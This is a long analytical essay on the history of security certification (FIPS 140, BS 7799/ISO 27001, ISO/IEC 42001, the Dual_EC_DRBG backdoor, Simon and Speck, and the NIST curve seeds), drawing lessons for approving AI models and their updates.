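Independent laboratories test cryptographic modules, and a joint American and Canadian programme, announced in July 1995, reviews their reports and issues certificates. Before the programme existed, each government office had to do its own assessments of encryption products, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). FISMA, a 2002 law, requires US federal agencies to use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information. An archived 2020 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data behind unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted, or "unprotected plaintext".

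The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, according to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page NIST still updates. The Orange Book led to 76 evaluations in about fifteen years. A module is much smaller than an operating system and easier to test, but the law must have helped too, because agencies are legally required to use validated modules, whereas they could drop an Orange Book class from a contract when it became inconvenient.

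### Eighteen years between versions

The main dates come from NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Development* (2017) and the official notice in the Federal Register (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | NIST publishes FIPS 140-1 |
| 2001 | FIPS 140-2 replaces it |
| Early 2005 | NIST announces work on FIPS 140-3 |
| July 2007 | First public draft |
| December 2009 | Second public draft |
| August 2012 | NIST asks for more comments on parts of the 2009 draft |
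| August 2015 | NIST asks whether to use the ISO/IEC standards instead |
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2020 | The programme starts accepting modules tested under it |

FIPS 140-2 required NIST to review the standard within five years, and NIST started a review on time. NIST officially explained the delay that followed in one sentence of the 2019 notice, which says there was no consensus to move forward until the 2012 revision of ISO/IEC 19790. The notice doesn't say who disagreed, or that NIST had decided to wait for ISO.

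Other documents suggest that there was little urgency and that software posed a real technical problem. The comments NIST received in 2005 supported keeping the standard, according to its 2007 notice (reproduced in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology July 13, 2007*, 2007). A blogger's report of a conference talk, *Randall Easter, NIST, Security Testing, Security Management & Assurance Group* (2014), describes FIPS 140-2 as built around hardware that ran DES. NIST held a workshop in 2008 to learn more about how software works, then changed the levels that software could reach and cut the standard's link to the Common Criteria. The 2007 draft had proposed a fifth level, which NIST (2009) dropped in the second draft.

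Waiting for ISO can therefore explain only part of the 14 years between 2005 and 2019. NIST spent the first five on its own drafts and on comments, which closed in March 2010. The period from then until the 2012 revision looks most like waiting. Once the international text existed, NIST took three years to ask the public about using it and almost four more to adopt it. That later delay did concern ISO, but NIST was deciding what to do with a finished standard, and it could have made that decision in 2013.

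### What NIST adopted and what it kept

NIST had good reasons to choose the international text. Under American law, agencies must use consensus standards where they can, and manufacturers sell encryption products worldwide. Of the 17 organisations and individuals who replied in 2015, eleven supported a revised standard, five were neutral and one was opposed. Nine said customers had asked about testing to the ISO standard.

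Seven were worried about the price. Anyone could read FIPS 140-2 for free, but ISO charges for its standards, which is awkward for students and small firms. NIST later offered a limited number of copies. Easter thought the ISO draft had circulated more widely than a NIST draft would have, but the blogger who reported Easter's talk replied that ISO's process was closed, so software developers had no chance to comment. Her objection was reasonable, given how much trouble software had caused in the earlier drafts.

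One respondent feared that the United States would have to accept whatever ISO did next. NIST dealt with this by adopting only the 2012 edition and reserving the right to write its own standard if a later edition wasn't good enough. The ISO text also allows national authorities to replace several of its annexes, which cover matters such as approved algorithms and user authentication. NIST replaced four with its own publications, which it can revise after a public consultation. It could therefore approve ML-KEM for use in validated modules without asking other countries to vote.

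This was a sensible division, and NIST could probably have adopted it years earlier. The delay seems to have done limited damage to security, because the requirements hardly changed. NIST says the major changes were limited to new requirements against non-invasive attacks, in which someone works out a key without opening the device, for instance by measuring its power use. Those requirements don't apply to pure software modules, such as the one for the programming language Go.

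NIST also adjusts the fixed text through official interpretations, which it calls implementation guidance. In one update, NIST changed a self-testing rule for the post-quantum algorithms from "shall" to "should" because some parts were hard to test. An ISO committee could have taken years to make such a small change.

### How a patch leaves a certificate behind

As with the Common Criteria, a certificate covers only one version. Suppose an agency uses version 3.1 of an encryption library:

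1. A laboratory tests version 3.1 on a particular operating system, and the programme issues a certificate for that combination.
2. A researcher publishes a flaw in version 3.1.
3. The manufacturer releases a corrected version 3.2, which no laboratory has tested. Only version 3.1 is validated.
4. The manufacturer hires a laboratory to test the change and report to the programme.
5. The programme reviews the report and validates version 3.2.

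Between the third step and the fifth, the agency has to break one of two rules. FISMA requires a validated module, and other federal rules require agencies to patch their software. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) strongly recommends patching first and revalidating quickly afterwards, but adds that the programme has neither the information nor the authority to decide for an agency. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with NIST's statement that unvalidated cryptography offers no protection, because correcting one line of a library does not leave the data unencrypted.

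The time needed for the last two steps depends on the change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) allows a lighter review if a manufacturer has changed less than 30% of the module's security features in each of several categories. Changing two of ten security services, for example, counts as 20%. Above the limit, the module needs a full new validation. The rule is easy to apply, but the number of changes is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, since a single mistake in generating keys can make a module insecure.

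NIST did not add a faster route for fixing publicly listed vulnerabilities until May 2018, 17 years after it published FIPS 140-2. Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) says the group behind the proposal, which included Thales, worked on it for two years. Under FIPS 140-2, NIST waived its fee for these fixes to encourage manufacturers to make them, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. The certificate kept its old expiry date, so a manufacturer couldn't use a small fix to gain another five years.

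FedRAMP, the programme that approves commercial cloud services for federal agencies, has taken a clearer position than NIST. Its January 2025 policy distinguishes an "update stream", which contains the latest patches, validated or not, from a stream of validated versions only. FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the update stream, because the risk from a known flaw can outweigh the assurance that validation gives. Cloud companies must record which modules they use and be able to show that each new major version was submitted for validation within six months of release.

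FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) makes this a general rule that accepts updates to modules with active validations. A note added in October 2026 excludes any new algorithm added by an update, because nobody has validated it in that module. The limit is reasonable, but it means cloud companies can't rely on the rule to introduce post-quantum encryption.

### The queue

In September 2020, just before the first FIPS 140-3 submissions, NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog". Five years later, 236 modules were in its review process, according to Lawlor (2025), a conference presentation from a testing laboratory's point of view. Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff and counted seven validations in August and September 2025. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years.

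In 2024 NIST introduced interim validations, which last two years instead of five and for which it checks less of the laboratory's work. Lawlor thought this hadn't shortened waiting times much. In October 2025 the programme told laboratories that it would also do narrower reviews of some simpler modules, such as level 1 software, and that it expected to clear the queue by the middle of 2026.

It missed that target. According to FedRAMP, 285 modules were in review in July 2026 and 234 were still at laboratories, while 614 had full certificates. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules in review on 30 November, a drop of more than a third. The narrower reviews may well have helped, but the gain came partly from checking less, and NIST hasn't shown whether reviewers now miss more faults.

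NIST isn't responsible for all of the waiting. About 50 of the modules on the November list were waiting for the laboratory to answer reviewers' comments. Other modules were still at laboratories and hadn't reached NIST. NIST's *IUT List*, which covers these, had 226 entries on 28 November, including several parts of Windows 11 version 24H2 that had been there since April 2025.

The wait matters most when people need a new algorithm quickly. NIST published two post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in August 2024. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, examined 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 and found only 23 that covered either algorithm. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has included both since April 2025 but did not receive its certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later. An agency may then have to wait for the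 maker of a product to build in the validated version. Validation has therefore become the slowest part of the move to post-quantum encryption for many agencies.

### The day the old certificates lapsed

NIST announced the end of FIPS 140-2 years in advance. By September 2020 it had said that the remaining certificates would move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. With some exceptions, it stopped accepting new modules under the old standard a year after that announcement. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the move on the day it happened.

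NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explains that agencies may still buy and use historical modules for existing systems, but new systems need FIPS 140-3. FedRAMP gave cloud companies whose replacement module was still awaiting approval three options: switch to a module already approved under FIPS 140-3, keep the historical module, or move early to the unapproved replacement. A company that chose either of the last two had to record it as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here".

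The sunset date pushed manufacturers to move to FIPS 140-3, but it also lengthened the validation queue. Manufacturers had to retest products against requirements that had barely changed, and a module that received its FIPS 140-2 certificate in September 2023 lost two of its normal five years of validity. The effect on patching was harsher because, according to Lawlor, laboratories could no longer submit revalidations under the old standard by October 2025. If a flaw was found in a FIPS 140-2 module after that, the manufacturer could fix it but could get the fixed version validated only under FIPS 140-3. NIST should have kept the route for security fixes open until the sunset date, or hired enough reviewers to handle the rush its deadline would cause.

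### Approving a model that keeps changing

A government that approves one version of an AI model will face the same problem. Suppose it approves a model for use in hospitals, and a month later users find a way to make the model give dangerous advice. The developer retrains the model to fix this. Until the government approves the new version, hospitals must choose between using it without approval and staying with a version they know is faulty.

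The government could adapt FedRAMP's rules to AI by approving a model along with its later updates, requiring the developer to submit each major version for testing by a deadline, and excluding new abilities from the approval until someone has tested them. A six-month deadline would probably be too long, since the developer may have released another version by then.

Both kinds of approval also leave out much of what surrounds the thing tested. Hurst (2026), in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts up many devices and can check that their software is genuine. The cryptography was sound, but researchers at Binarly, a company he advises, found flaws in the code around that check. Likewise, a model that behaves well in a laboratory may cause trouble in a product that lets it read emails from strangers and act on them.

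The comparison with AI doesn't hold for updates. When a manufacturer patches an encryption library, engineers can compare the old and new code, and the laboratory can repeat only the tests that the change affects. Comparing a model's weights before and after retraining doesn't reliably show which behaviours have changed, so testers have no good equivalent of the 30% rule and may need to repeat the whole evaluation.

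Preferring the latest version is also riskier for AI models than for encryption software. A fix to an encryption library seldom adds dangerous capabilities, but a new version of a model may refuse more harmful requests and also be better at breaking into computers. A government could reasonably let developers add a filter or block a harmful request immediately, but still require that a retrained model be tested before release.

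## BS 7799: a British code of practice that became ISO/IEC 27001

A validated encryption module doesn't help much if a former employee's password still works or the backups turn out to be blank. In 1993 Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies wrote a code of practice for problems like these, according to *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016). *Information Security Standards*, a paper on why firms adopted the code, names Shell and several major banks among the organisations that helped. The code described practices that well-run companies already followed.

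BSI's *Information security management* (1995) made the code a national standard, BS 7799, that February. It gave advice on matters such as staff, locks, passwords, backups and legal duties, and companies could skip any advice that didn't suit them. BSI later added a second part with requirements that an auditor could check. ISO adopted the two parts separately and gave them new numbers.

| British standard | Contents | International version |
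|---|---|---|
| BS 7799 Part 1 (1995) | Advice on security controls, worded as what an organisation "should" do | ISO/IEC 17799 (2000, revised 2005), renumbered ISO/IEC 27002 in 2007 |
| BS 7799 Part 2 (1998) | Requirements for managing security, worded as what it "shall" do | ISO/IEC 27001 (2005, revised 2013 and 2022) |

### Turning advice into requirements

An auditor can't fail a company for leaving out an optional control, so Part 2, which BSI published in February 1998, set requirements for how a company chooses its controls. The company decides which part of its business to cover, lists the risks there, and decides which of them it can accept. It then selects controls for the rest and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out others. Managers have to check that the controls work and fix any that don't. The auditor checks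 that the company has done all this, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

The DTI wanted a more demanding certificate alongside the ordinary one, for which an accredited firm sends its own staff to do the audit. Under the DTI's scheme, c:cure, each auditor also had to pass a personal assessment. The DTI allocated £1 million to it, and a minister launched it in April 1998. A former DTI official remembered a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. By July 2000 there were ten.

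Silva and colleagues interviewed 14 people involved in the scheme. Some blamed the assessments, which only eleven auditors had passed by November 1999, four of them provisionally. One applicant recalled that an assessor from quality management could not understand why the application named no clients, although the applicant's contract forbade naming them. Companies could also get the ordinary certificate for less, sometimes from BSI itself, even while a BSI sub-unit managed c:cure. Foreign supporters of BS 7799 had little use for a purely British certificate, and one country refused to support the scheme. The steering committee closed c:cure in October 2000.

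Silva and colleagues suspect that companies would have adopted c:cure widely if the government had made it compulsory. They are probably right, since a legal requirement greatly increased the use of FIPS 140. But British companies would then have paid extra for a certificate that customers abroad didn't recognise.

### Seven votes to eight

BSI first proposed its code to ISO in 1996, and ISO's members narrowly rejected it. Australia and New Zealand published a version anyway, replacing the references to British laws with their own. The Netherlands also adopted the code and had a certification scheme running by early 1997, a year before Britain.

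In October 1999 BSI tried again, submitting a new edition of Part 1 through the fast track, which takes a finished national text straight to the enquiry vote. The draft passed in August 2000. By then South Africa was basing its own code on BS 7799, according to ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000).

Opponents made a last attempt to stop publication in November 2000, when JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, met in Tromsø, Norway. They wanted ISO to hold back the text until its inconsistencies with an existing set of security guidelines, technical report 13335, were resolved. Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States supported the motion. Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Britain opposed it, and four countries abstained (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2000). The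 motion failed by one vote, and ISO/IEC 17799 came out on 1 December. Australia and the Netherlands were already using the British code at home, and the motion would have had a majority if either had changed sides.

The objectors were also unhappy about the status of the text. ISO and IEC had published the older guidelines as a technical report, which carries less weight than a standard, because countries' requirements differed. Alicia Clay of NIST, who sat on the committee editing ISO/IEC 17799, said in CIO's *Guiding Lite* that many countries would have been happy to make the British code a technical report too. Some critics complained that the fast track left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards, which seems fair, because no international working group had reconciled the two texts. JTC 1 apparently saw the problem too, since at the same meeting it unanimously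 reminded ISO and IEC officials of their duty to check fast-track drafts for contradictions.

### The 2005 revision

After losing the vote, the objectors helped rewrite the text. By November 2002 the revision had two editors, one German and one British, and the United States strongly favoured a major overhaul. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) criticised the first edition as too shallow to support either certification or a thorough review of an organisation's security. Clay's more defensive reason for taking part was to make sure that any result was "something U.S. business can live with".

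The new edition of ISO/IEC 17799, published in June 2005, added a section on assessing and treating risk and a chapter on handling security incidents, which had not been among the first edition's ten main topics. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005) called the standard the world's most-used information security framework.

ISO/IEC 27001, based on Part 2, followed that October. For the previous five years, companies could follow an international code but get a certificate only for the British standard. The certifiable part had stayed under British control while ISO's members argued over the advice. The change was a nuisance for companies that already had a certificate, because they needed a new one. *Touchdown for ISO27000*, in iTnews, noted that the industry had also spent ten years getting used to the name 7799.

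ISO and IEC have revised ISO/IEC 27001 only twice since 2005, in 2013 and 2022. The 2022 edition cut the list of controls from 114 to 93, according to IA-UK's *ISO 27001*, and organisations had until 31 October 2025 to switch. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026) adds that a 2024 amendment on climate change applies and that there is no 2026 edition. Gaps of eight and nine years would be far too long for a test of an AI model's hacking ability. They do less harm here because the requirements contain little about specific technologies. A company that replaces passwords with fingerprint readers, for example, still has to decide who may see which files.

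### Why other countries accepted it

The British code already had users in several countries when ISO's members approved it, unlike WAPI, a Chinese wireless security standard that they rejected in 2006. Adopting the code also committed a government to very little. Australia only had to change the names of some laws to adopt BS 7799, whereas a country using the Orange Book had to accept the American military's idea of a secure computer. Governments didn't have to agree on which controls were best, because a hospital and an oil company can follow the same code with quite different controls.

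It must also have helped that certification cost far less than a Common Criteria evaluation of a single firewall. One consultant told Silva and colleagues that a three-year certificate would probably cost a company £3,000 to £5,000, and that even this was hard to justify to management.

Some critics thought the code was too general to be of use to anyone. Gossels and Mackey, two American consultants writing in SC Media's *ISO 17799*, replied that this flexibility was its greatest strength. They kept meeting executives who believed that a firewall had solved their security problems, and the code listed everything else those executives had to think about. Gossels and Mackey sold assessments based on the code, so they had a reason to like it. But they also told readers that formal certification made no sense except in very unusual circumstances, which makes their praise for the code more believable.

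### What an auditor checks and what a laboratory tests

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management standard that sets requirements for how an organisation handles information security. TÜV SÜD (2025), a German certification company, issued an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to DIN, Germany's national standards body, for the development, operation and support of its digital platforms. The certificate confirms that an audit found DIN's management of the platforms' security to meet the standard, but not that any of the platforms would withstand an attack.

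A Common Criteria laboratory, by contrast, takes one version of a firewall, tests its functions and looks for known flaws. It cannot know whether the customer will install the firewall properly or let a former employee keep an administrator's password. In 2002, NIST described the British code as concerned with the non-technical side of installed systems and the Common Criteria as concerned with the technical features of products.

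The two kinds of certificate also differ in whether they remain valid after a software patch. If DIN patches one of its platforms tomorrow, its certificate will still be valid, because it covers how DIN handles patches. A patched encryption module has to go back to the laboratory, a delay that management certificates avoid only because they never covered the software itself.

A management certificate can mislead buyers. The certified organisation chooses what the certificate covers, so it might include its data centre but leave out the call centre where staff read customers' files. It also decides how much risk to accept, and may accept more than its customers would like.

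### Many certificates, little evidence about breaches

Around the time ISO adopted the code, only 40 British companies had a certificate for Part 2, according to TrainingZone's *UK security code of practice adopted worldwide*, although thousands of organisations around the world used the code. ISO (2017) counted 33,290 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 worldwide at the end of 2016. By the end of 2024 there were 96,709, covering 179,877 sites, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual figures. The United States, where many companies had been unenthusiastic about the code from the start, had 4,260 certificates, less than 5% of the total.

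The 2024 total is about twice the 47,291 reported for 2023, but certification probably didn't double. For 2024, ISO switched from voluntary reports by certification companies to a central database, so much of the increase may come from better counting. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced the 2025 survey, which should give a fairer idea of growth.

The evidence that certification prevents breaches is much weaker than the evidence that it is popular. The ISO Survey doesn't record breaches, and comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies would not show whether certification prevents them. Companies that seek a certificate may already have been more careful, or they may hold data that attracts more attacks. A company that monitors its systems well will also discover breaches that a careless one misses, and so look worse. A convincing study would follow similar companies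 before and after some of them were certified, and count only breaches inside the certified scope.

The head of information security at a bank told Silva and colleagues that the bank's contracts required partners to match BS 7799 or an equivalent, and gave the bank the right to audit them. The bank saw no need to ask for certificates as well. It evidently valued the code but trusted its own inspections more than a certificate. This is only one interview from the early 2000s, though, and a small customer that cannot inspect its suppliers might reasonably want the certificate.

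### ISO/IEC 42001 and the safety of AI models

In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001. The organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses its risks and the possible effects of its systems on people and society. It then selects controls, explains its choices in a statement of applicability, and keeps checking whether the controls work. The standard does not prescribe a test of dangerous capabilities or a score at which a developer must hold back a model.

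Suppose two developers test whether their models will help someone make a pathogen. One refuses to release a model that gives useful help once in 10,000 attempts, while the other tolerates once in 100. Both could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 if they set their limits through a proper risk assessment, kept records and followed their own rules. A buyer who saw only the certificates could not tell which model was more dangerous.

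The certificate is still useful evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for the risks of its AI, and that the company follows up on the problems it finds. A test of the model can't show either of these things, and even an excellent test is useless if managers ignore the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 also suits products that change quickly, because a developer doesn't lose its certificate each time it retrains a model. It could help with Patel's idea of certifying the process behind frequent updates. A government would have to add spot checks of the models themselves, with its own tests and thresholds, but it could revise these tests and thresholds as often as it liked without changing the management standard.

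## Dual_EC_DRBG, Simon and Speck: distrust of one country's designs

The NSA breaks foreign codes and also helps write the standards that protect American data, so people have suspected it of weakening standards to help its own spying. BSI's code of practice raised no such suspicion. The NSA almost certainly did not plant a weakness in DES, but it very probably did plant one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that it designed and that both ISO and NIST approved.

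### How two constants could hide a key

Computers need numbers that nobody can guess, especially for making secret keys. A computer gathers a little true randomness from unpredictable events inside the machine, and a random number generator turns it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program requests random data, the generator calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become keys, while others are sent unencrypted over the network when two machines set up a secure connection. Anyone who can work out the state from a public output can predict all later outputs, including those used as keys.

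Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number to get another point is easy, but no practical way was known to work back from the result to the number. If the generator's state is *s*, the output comes from *s*Q and the next state from *s*P.

Suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person can reconstruct the point *s*Q from one output and multiply it by *d* to get *s*P, which reveals the next state. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses to restore them.

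Such a *d* exists for any P and Q, so the danger depends on whether anyone knows it. If the designers had derived Q from a public starting value by a fixed procedure, they would have found it very hard to find *d*. The NSA said only that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way.

### ISO first, then NIST

By the summer of 2003, an ISO/IEC sub-committee was well into drafting a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on a draft, 19 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and the NSA's points. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), ISO switched to the American text and published it two years later as ISO/IEC 18031. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* (Ashur and Luykx) dates publication to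 November 2005. NIST published its own version, Special Publication 800-90, seven months later.

Some of the Americans working on the text already had reason to worry. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the drafting committee where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was essentially the public half of a random key pair. He added that the NSA had vetoed a safer way of generating it and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this in public. By January 2005, two cryptographers at Certicom had worked out the back door and described it in a patent application. They apparently didn't report it to the committee, but a Microsoft researcher did later that year.

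NIST released a free draft in December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was biased. Dropping more bits from each output would have reduced the bias and also made the back door impractical. The NSA told NIST that this wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted its word.

NIST added instructions for generating one's own P and Q, but advised against using them. It also refused to validate a module under FIPS 140 unless the module used the NSA's points. The NSA argued that existing devices already used those points. This was a weak reason to freeze the constants, because two machines can communicate even if they use different random number generators. NIST could have recommended new points without breaking existing devices.

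### Six years from warning to withdrawal

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a large cryptography conference. After the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and kept Dual EC.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the *Times*, the NSA had written the standard, engineered its weakness and pushed it on the international group, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. Dark Reading reported that NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in 2014.

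By then more than 50 validated modules included Dual EC, though NIST pointed out that this didn't mean many products used it. The validated version of OpenSSL failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so nobody could have used it there without first fixing the fault, which the testing laboratory had missed. But RSA Security had made Dual EC the default in its widely sold BSAFE library, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so.

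In May 2014, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and had assumed that nobody else would choose something so slow and ugly. He added that others were free to use different constants and that no critic had shown the attack working in real life. But researchers had posted a practical demonstration a month earlier. They put points with a known *d* into real encryption libraries and recovered the keys of secure connections, in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE and about three hours in the worst case for Microsoft's library. George's account also doesn't explain the payment to RSA Security or why NIST would validate only the NSA's points. Nobody outside the NSA can prove that it kept the original *d*, but the leaked memos and the payment make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

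### The outside review of NIST

NIST asked its main advisory committee, VCAT, to review how it wrote cryptographic standards. The committee appointed seven outside experts, and VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes their individual assessments. NIST staff admitted to the experts that they had asked whether they thought Dual_EC_DRBG had a trap door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

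Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, found that nobody on NIST's staff at the time was an expert in elliptic curves, so NIST deferred to the NSA, which had such experts. The law required NIST to consult the NSA but not to obey it.

The experts disagreed about motives. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trap door. Steve Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, saw no clear sign in NIST's account that either agency had acted deliberately. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to rule out complicity. Their disagreement is unsurprising, since they had only a few weeks and couldn't see all the documents.

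VCAT recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly, use competitions where possible and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Felten also wanted NIST to keep paywalled material out of its standards, since the price stops outside experts from checking it. Five years later, NIST based FIPS 140-3 on an ISO standard that costs money.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers it had designed for small, cheap devices such as sensors. In October 2014, about a year after the Snowden reports, it proposed them for ISO/IEC's standard on lightweight ciphers. In *Simon, Speck and ISO*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Salz (2014) objected that the ciphers were unstudied, that small devices could manage with AES, and that the source was untrustworthy.

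In early responses, Russia and the United States supported the ciphers while Germany and Norway opposed them, a split that didn't follow the usual alliances. NSA employees edited the draft, so they were responsible for answering objections to their own designs. For years they did not explain why they thought the ciphers were secure. In *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, Ashur and Luykx (2018) accused the agency of systematically refusing to explain its choices. Ashur and Luykx were among the ciphers' opponents, and much of what outsiders know about these closed meetings comes from them.

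The NSA released a design rationale in 2017, which started a new argument over the ciphers' security margins. A cipher's security margin is the share of its scrambling rounds that known attacks can't reach. The NSA put the margin at about 30% on average and never below 25%. Delegates used the document's figures to calculate margins of at most 18.2% for Speck and between 12.5% and 27.8% for all but one version of Simon. The designers replied that critics had mistaken a cautious upper limit for an exact value. They also lowered one of their own estimates, but would not say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics hadn't published.

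The draft needed the support of two-thirds of the countries voting for or against it. Three ballots between early 2017 and early 2018 went 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8. Only the second met the threshold, but delegates judged that serious objections remained. When the working group met in Wuhan, China, in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. The group said its decision was not a judgment of the ciphers' security.

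NSA officials said of Simon and Speck, "We firmly believe they are secure," in a Reuters report republished by The Fiscal Times. The officials may well be right. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers had back doors, although he had been one of the loudest critics of Dual EC. An agency that breaks codes also has reason not to list the attacks it knows. But delegates could not distinguish this secrecy from the kind that had protected Dual EC, and some traced their scepticism to that episode. Their other objections included the lack of a clear need for the ciphers and some partial attacks by academics.

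The ISO/IEC sub-committee for barcodes and radio tags accepted Simon and Speck in 2018, the same year another international committee rejected them. It published the two NSA ciphers in parts 21 and 22 of ISO/IEC 29167 as options for protecting communication with tags.

### Would an international group have stopped Dual EC?

One commenter in an online discussion of AI safety standards concluded that criteria should come from international groups, because a country's intelligence agency can subvert its standards body. For instance, an agency doing something dangerous with AI might make sure that the national criteria didn't forbid it.

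It is reasonable to distrust one country's designs, but Dual EC is poor evidence that international standardization is the remedy. ISO approved it before NIST did, at one country's request, and replaced a draft that most voting members had just accepted. The ISO text also cost money, so fewer outsiders could examine it. NIST's draft was free, and public review found the faults that ISO's members had missed. Gjøsteen sent his objection within three months of the draft's release.

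Simon and Speck are better evidence for the commenter's view. At ISO, foreign experts could persuade their countries to vote against the NSA, whereas at NIST they could only send comments. But countries also had votes in 2005, when ISO adopted Dual EC. By 2014 their delegates knew about the suspected backdoor in Dual EC, and they expected the designers of Simon and Speck to justify their choices before the ciphers could be approved. A national AI institute could likewise require anyone who proposes a test or threshold to justify it, without waiting for an international body.

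Scrutiny is also useful only if someone has a duty to act on it. NIST heard a full public explanation of the back door in 2007 but waited six years for proof of bad intentions. It should have withdrawn Dual EC in 2007, since it had three other generators in the same publication and gained almost nothing by keeping a doubtful one. If an AI benchmark is classified, outsiders may not even be able to give a warning, because they can't examine it.

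### The seeds that came from a clock

The NSA also supplied the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000, which became some of the most widely used. Each of the disputed curves comes from a seed, a 20-byte number that a fixed procedure scrambles into the curve's parameters. The scrambling prevents anyone from picking a particular curve directly. But if the NSA had known of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and published one that gave a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) showed that how hard such sabotage is depends partly on which justifications for a curve the public will accept.

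The public had accepted the NIST curves without any justification. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that Weis asked NIST in 2019 for records of how the seeds were made, and NIST replied that it had none. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgot the wording.

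Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) settled the question of where the seeds came from in October 2026. The NSA had generated them with drand48, an ordinary random number generator found on many computers, using the clock time as its starting value. The program took 20 bytes at a time and rejected those that gave unsuitable curves. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the program and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, for example, came from a clock time of 01:52:34 universal time on 16 August 1997.

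This leaves very little room for sabotage. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion options. The attack that critics described needed 2^70, or roughly a billion trillion. Valsorda still can't explain why the NSA published only about half of the suitable seeds, but his estimate allows for that. An innocent origin doesn't guarantee a strong curve, and Valsorda's doubts about 256-bit curves that December were unrelated to the seeds.

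Most researchers had trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda thinks years of speculation damaged confidence in sound systems, and in 2014 Felten urged NIST to generate a new set. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says the suspicion was not unreasonable after Dual EC. The NSA had been equally silent about both sets of constants, so outsiders couldn't tell which one it was hiding something about. If the NSA had named the generator and the starting times in 2000, anyone could have checked the seeds in an afternoon.

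## WAPI and SEED: national standards imposed at home

When the NSA offered Dual EC to other countries, it published the algorithm and hid only the origin of two constants. China went further in 2003, when it made a wireless security standard called WAPI compulsory and kept its cipher secret. South Korea had published its own cipher, SEED, a few years earlier, but then built online banking rules around it that proved very hard to remove. Both countries started with a reasonable complaint about the foreign technology available.

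### What was wrong with Wi-Fi

Anyone near a wireless network can pick up its signals, so the devices on it have to encrypt what they send. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States, writes the 802.11 standards behind Wi-Fi. The original protection scheme in these standards was Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) explains that WEP used a weak 40-bit key, which everyone on the network had to share.

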